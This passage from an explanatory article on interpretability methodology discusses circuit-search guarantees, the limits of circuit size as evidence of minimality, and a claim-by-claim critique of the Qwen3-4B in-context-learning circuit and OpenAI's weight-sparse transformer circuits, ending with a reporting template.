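3. When the search considered c, its current circuit still contained all of C, since the search never adds anything. Without c, that circuit therefore still contained all of C′.
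4. By monotonicity, a circuit that contains C′ is sufficient. So the current circuit was sufficient without c.
5. The search would then have removed c. But c is in C, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

For a model with 144 heads, the search takes 144 tests of sufficiency. Its guarantee doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because it doesn't limit the size of the final circuit. In the lamp example with switch E, the search returns {A, B1} if it tries removing E first and B2 before B1, even though {E} is smaller.

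Monotonicity fails when parts cancel each other. In Niels and Iván's example, {A} is sufficient, but adding −1 makes it insufficient. Starting from {A, −1, +1}, the search returns all three nodes because none can be removed by itself, and a second pass doesn't change the result. Hadad and colleagues build infinitely many small networks on this pattern to show that the search can fail without monotonicity. The IOI circuit isn't monotonic either, since adding heads to the smaller naive circuit made it less faithful.

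A stricter test of sufficiency can restore monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to match the model for every input in a continuous region and for all values that the other components can take from a region at least as large. A component added to the circuit then takes a value that the test already covered, so adding it can't make a sufficient circuit insufficient.

This argument depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that any mixture of activations from different inputs could occur for some single input, but components that respond to the same input usually vary together. The second is that the circuit's own components keep their values from the intact run. In an ordinary knockout, later components are recomputed from altered inputs and may take values the test never covered.

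Checking a continuous region requires a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs, and such programs can't yet handle large language models. Hadad and colleagues therefore used vision models with 8 to 72 components. They compared three searches on 50 images of handwritten digits. The binary search was the fastest but left the largest circuits, and removing components one at a time took longer but left smaller ones. The slowest search, which works from removal sets, is the only one that also gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. If a faster search finds a circuit of exactly that size, no smaller circuit exists, provided that monotonicity holds.

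*Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to certify that the discovered circuit stays the same when the data used to find it change slightly. Such a guarantee would not rule out superfluous edges, because the search could return the same ones every time.

### Why a low edge count is not evidence of minimality

A circuit can be a small percentage of the model and still contain unnecessary parts. Researchers often report this percentage, and readers may mistake it for evidence of minimality, which depends on how the circuit compares with other circuits rather than with the whole model. For example, the IOI circuit has only 1.1% of GPT-2 small's combinations of heads and token positions, yet about a fifth of its edges can be removed.

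The researcher may also have set the count in advance. A search for the 100 edges with the largest estimated effects returns 100 edges, whether the task needs 20 or 2,000. If the task needs 2,000, the circuit is small because it is insufficient. The count also depends on the choice of units. Merging the two cancelling constants lowers the node count without changing the computation, and the count of 26 heads excludes every MLP layer.

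A circuit can also be small because the test of sufficiency was easy. Hadad and colleagues ran their one-at-a-time search twice on several image classifiers. In the first run, they checked each circuit only on sample images. In the second, they proved that its output stayed close to the model's for all small changes to those images.

| Images | Components in model | Average circuit, sample check | Share of these that hold for all small changes | Average circuit, proof |
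|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Photographs of objects and animals | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |

The sample check gave smaller circuits in every case, but most of them failed on slightly altered images. So some of the components the check discarded were probably doing something that the samples didn't reveal. The proofs for a single circuit took about 10 to 50 minutes on average, while the sample check took a fraction of a second.

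A low count also doesn't rule out smaller circuits elsewhere. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that we should expect many candidates because the number of possible sets of edges grows so fast with the size of the model that some very different sets will add nearly the same total to the logits. Finding one of them doesn't show whether a smaller one exists.

A record of attempts to shrink the circuit is more informative than the count. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines how much of a small group of neurons is necessary and whether separate parts of the group are each sufficient. If two separate parts are, the group isn't subset-minimal, however few neurons it has. A researcher who has removed edges singly, in pairs and in larger groups without finding a sufficient subset can report that and call the result "the smallest circuit our search found".

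## Judging two recent circuits claim by claim

Gao and Gao report results under the 2022 headings of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Researchers at OpenAI describe their much smaller circuits as "necessary and sufficient". Applying the reading procedure to both papers shows which of these claims the experiments support.

### A circuit for in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Gao and Gao studied a simple case, in which the prompt lists up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ends with a new sentence and an arrow. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer from the examples that, say, "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" unpleasant ones. They scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. A margin of 2 means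 the right label is about seven times as probable as the other.

According to Gao and Gao, attention heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the vector of the label after it. At the final arrow, "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them, while "brake" heads work against the most recent label. The original list for Qwen3-4B contains 67 of the model's 1,152 heads.

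Their summary sentence is "The named heads alone reproduce the behaviour", which is a claim of sufficiency. They also call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. They do not claim it is minimal.

The sufficiency test replaces the outputs of the other heads only at the final arrow. The model runs normally everywhere else, so the label positions already hold the classes of their sentences. The test also replaces only heads, so the MLP layers still run. In a separate experiment with arbitrary labels, removing all but the late MLP layers lowered the margin by 1.1 nats. Gao and Gao acknowledge that the test covers only the final reading step, and they support the earlier step with patching. Changing one example's sentence to the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Patching only what later heads match against at the label positions, in layers 21 to 29, lowered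 it by 2.35 nats.

**Sufficiency.** The table shows the margins when the other heads' outputs at the final arrow are replaced with their outputs from another prompt with the same pair of labels. "Symbol" labels are words like "foo", and "rare" labels are words like "zorp".

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
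| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads from the same layers | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao report that the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. That figure is for 79 heads: the original 67 plus 12 they added after knocking out heads one at a time. Calculated from the margins in the table, the circuit keeps 49% for symbol labels and 59% for rare labels. With mean ablation, it keeps 60% and 77%.

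The 189-head circuit adds 110 heads found on prompts whose labels are ordinary words such as "animal". It more than doubles the intact model's margin, so it is easily good enough to do the task. But its score is further from the model's than the score of the 79-head circuit, or even that of 189 random heads. The random heads miss by 0.64 and 0.98, while the circuit overshoots by 0.89 and 1.26. That overshoot is an error if the question is whether the circuit reproduces the model.

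The best evidence of reproduction comes from prompts with ordinary words as labels. Gao and Gao ran each prompt twice, once with the labels exchanged, and averaged the two margins to isolate the part of the margin that follows the examples. This part is 2.87 in the intact model. The 189 heads fell short by only 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.71 below the model to 0.38 above it. But with mean ablation, they exceeded the model's value by 0.97.

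Gao and Gao first used averages over natural text as the reference values, replacing the output of each head they did not keep with its average. The margin fell to about −0.8 whether they kept the named heads, a random set or none, so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. The natural-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over task prompts were.

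Taking replacement values from task prompts caused a different problem. The data file stored each set of sentences several times in a row with different labels, and the first version of the test used the next prompt in the file. For symbol labels, that prompt contained the same sentences with another pair of invented labels, so the replacement values carried helpful information about the answer. The 79-head circuit appeared to beat the model by 0.49, but it fell short by 0.28 with a properly matched prompt. Gao and Gao describe this error in an appendix. Because the choice of prompt can change the result this much, a report should specify exactly which prompts supplied the replacement values.

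**Necessity.** Gao and Gao write that no single reader or brake is necessary. The largest drop from any single knockout was 0.14, and the largest from knocking out a reader was 0.09. These drops are small but not negligible. On another set of prompts, the strongest reader accounted for 18% of the intact margin, so whether it counts as necessary depends on the threshold.

The evidence for joint necessity is stronger. Knocking out 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while knocking out 20 random heads raised it by 0.02. For the whole circuit, the clearest result comes from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Removing the 189 heads at the final arrow lowered the margin by 0.61 for symbol labels and 1.00 for rare ones, almost the same as removing every head there (0.60 and 1.00).

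**Completeness.** To look for missing parts, Gao and Gao removed the heads outside the circuit, one band of layers at a time. For the 189-head circuit, removing them lowered the margin slightly in the early layers, by 0.07 and 0.17, and raised it in the two later bands, by 0.35 to 0.99. They conclude that the circuit is complete where the mechanism operates.

This supports the narrower claim that few helpful heads are missing from the later layers. Heads whose removal raises the margin by up to 0.99 still affect the behaviour, as the negative name movers do in the IOI circuit. Gao and Gao do not report removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model, as the 2022 test requires. But that test includes the case where no heads are removed, and in that case the 189-head circuit differs from the model by 0.89 and 1.26, so it is not complete in the 2022 sense on these prompts.

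For their second sense of completeness, Gao and Gao tested groups of heads on prompts they had not used to choose them. The 0.74 drop for the readers comes from such prompts. Knocking out 24 brakes on new prompts raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter beyond the sample used to select them.

The new prompts came from the same pools of sentences, though, so the check is weak evidence about other kinds of prompt. In Qwen3-4B, when the labels were ordinary words, the heads identified up to that point kept only 24% of the part of the margin that follows the examples. The corresponding circuits in the study's other two models kept 44% and 47%. That shortfall led to the search for the extra heads.

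**Minimality.** Gao and Gao did not run the 2022 minimality test. They argue that the model needs many heads because no single head has a large enough output. If no head can directly add more than 0.2 to the margin, a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5). They describe groups of heads by the information the heads read and write instead of looking for a minimal list.

The argument explains why one head is not enough, but seven heads is far fewer than 79 or 189. Their follow-up also shows that output size is only part of the explanation. With 17 of 20 readers knocked out, the margin for rare labels was 0.89 below normal. Quadrupling the remaining three readers' outputs raised it only to 0.46 below normal, so the missing heads had supplied something that the other three could not. The argument also does not replace the minimality test, which a head can pass even if it matters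 only after other heads are removed. Some of the heads on the list could still be superfluous.

The evidence supports the claim that, at the final position of two-class labelling prompts, with everything earlier and the MLP layers intact, 79 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads keep between 49% and 77% of the average margin, depending on the labels and the knockout. With arbitrary labels, 189 heads more than double the margin, so they can do the task but do not reproduce the model's score.

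### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to isolate. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

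They tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node in their circuits is much smaller than an attention head. It is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

They extracted a circuit for each task as follows:

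1. Give every node an on/off switch, and train the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
2. Fix every switched-off node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Choose the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. A circuit that gave the right answer a probability of 86% every time would have this loss.
4. Rescale and shift the circuit's logits, because pruned models are often too confident or not confident enough.

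Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, on average, than those from an ordinary model with a similar loss on its training data. The researchers also examined three circuits by hand:

| Task | Size of the circuit described | Edges joining the described parts to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41, including the 9 in the circuit |
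| Close a flat or a nested list | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The list-closing circuit is so small partly because the researchers edited it. In the model, the fourth attention layer amplifies a signal from the third, and a late MLP layer boosts the result. The researchers removed these parts and multiplied two of the remaining activations to compensate. The description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can conceal other computation, and they checked that a simple multiple of the earlier signal could replace most of what the fourth attention layer wrote to that signal's channel. But the seven nodes are sufficient only after the rescaling, which is not part of the original model.

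The summary sentence calls the circuits "necessary and sufficient for the model's behavior on these tasks". As evidence of sufficiency, a circuit reaches the target loss when every other node is fixed at its average. But the search continues until it finds a circuit that does this, so the search itself partly guarantees the result. The loss also compares the circuit's output with the right answer rather than the model's answer. The experiment therefore shows that the circuit can do the task, with help from the adjusted logits, but not that it reproduces the model's behavior.

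"Necessary" here means jointly necessary. Gao and colleagues removed each circuit, left the rest of the model running, and found that performance was "severely impaired". They plot the losses but give no numbers in the text. Numbers would help, because a circuit can be large enough to be sufficient but too small to be jointly necessary. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer, 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons kept at least 95% of the expected word's probability. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases.

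Joint necessity on one task also does not show that the circuit is specific to that task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Gao and colleagues did not test completeness in the 2022 sense. They do say that mean ablation gives "more complete" circuits than patching between paired prompts. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the nodes that copy the name. This is a reason to prefer mean ablation to patching, but it does not show that the resulting circuits are complete.

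The paper calls its circuits "minimal", but it also reports that the search leaves in some nodes with a negligible effect, which the researchers then removed by hand. "The smallest circuit our search found" would be more accurate.

Their strongest evidence about how the model works is that the list-closing circuit predicted two of the model's mistakes. A circuit that merely scored well would be unlikely to do this. One channel in the circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The researchers found this error in the full model, and even in ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error.

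**Later criticism.** In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the method on small two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but Drori also found that a readable circuit could misdescribe the model:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a woman with "when". The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.
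- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.
- **Wrong generalisation.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works too. Drori ran the search 100 times on such prompts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits had learned the second rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

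These results undermine a defence that Gao and colleagues give for mean ablation. They argue that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. In Drori's experiments, a search over thousands of nodes found combinations that did help. Gao and colleagues' necessity test offers only partial protection, because the full model may need a node for a different purpose than it serves in the circuit.

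Drori's experiments show that the search can produce misleading circuits, but not that the published string-closing circuit is one of them, because they used different models and tasks. Drori also replaced activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits, and acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, and that their circuits do not fully pass it.

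A commenter on Drori's post suggests a harder test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an optimiser searches for the combination of other nodes whose knockout raises the loss most. A circuit could then no longer pass just because one particular combination of knockouts happens to keep the loss low.

The summary sentence could become "For 20 simple Python tasks, we found small sets of nodes that reach a chosen loss when all other nodes are fixed at their averages and we recalibrate the logits. Removing a task's set severely damages the model's performance on that task."

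### A reporting template

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes an automated audit for claims about minimal circuits. Its checklist includes sufficiency, necessity, small size, new data, comparison baselines and stability across random seeds. In the example output, sufficiency and necessity each get a tick, but a tick for sufficiency could mean that a circuit keeps half of the model's score or nearly all of it. The template below has a space for the number instead of a tick.

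Judging a circuit also means checking which alternatives remain, because reasonable choices of method can lead to very different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, and 7,561 of them produced a claim. Two of the resulting circuits typically shared only 4% of their combined parts. Mahale used a fixed procedure to turn each circuit into a written statement about the model, and the statements disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. They still disagreed in 27.1% of pairs when Mahale held circuit size constant and left it out of the statement.

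The right-hand column fills in the template for OpenAI's string-closing circuit.

| Line | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model does, and the score | Chooses the matching closing quotation mark; cross-entropy loss |
| Prompts | Where they came from, and whether the search used them | Pairs of Python snippets that differ in the opening quotation mark; the search used this task's prompts |
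| Components considered | What the experiment could remove, and what always kept running | Neurons, attention channels, and residual reads and writes; a table of next-token frequencies always ran |
| Knockout used | The replacement value, its source and the positions affected | Average activation over the training data, at every position |
| Sufficiency | F(C) next to F(M) | Near-perfect on the task with 12 nodes; match to the full model not reported |
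| Necessity | The drop for each component, and for the whole circuit | Individual: not reported. Joint: "severely impaired", no figure in the text |
| Completeness | The largest gap after removing the same parts from both, and how many sets were tried | Not tested |
| Minimality | Which kind, and the attempts to shrink the circuit | Not tested; researchers removed some extra nodes by hand |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Rival circuits, other settings, and other roles for the same parts | Other small circuits for the task; nodes that do a different job in the full model |
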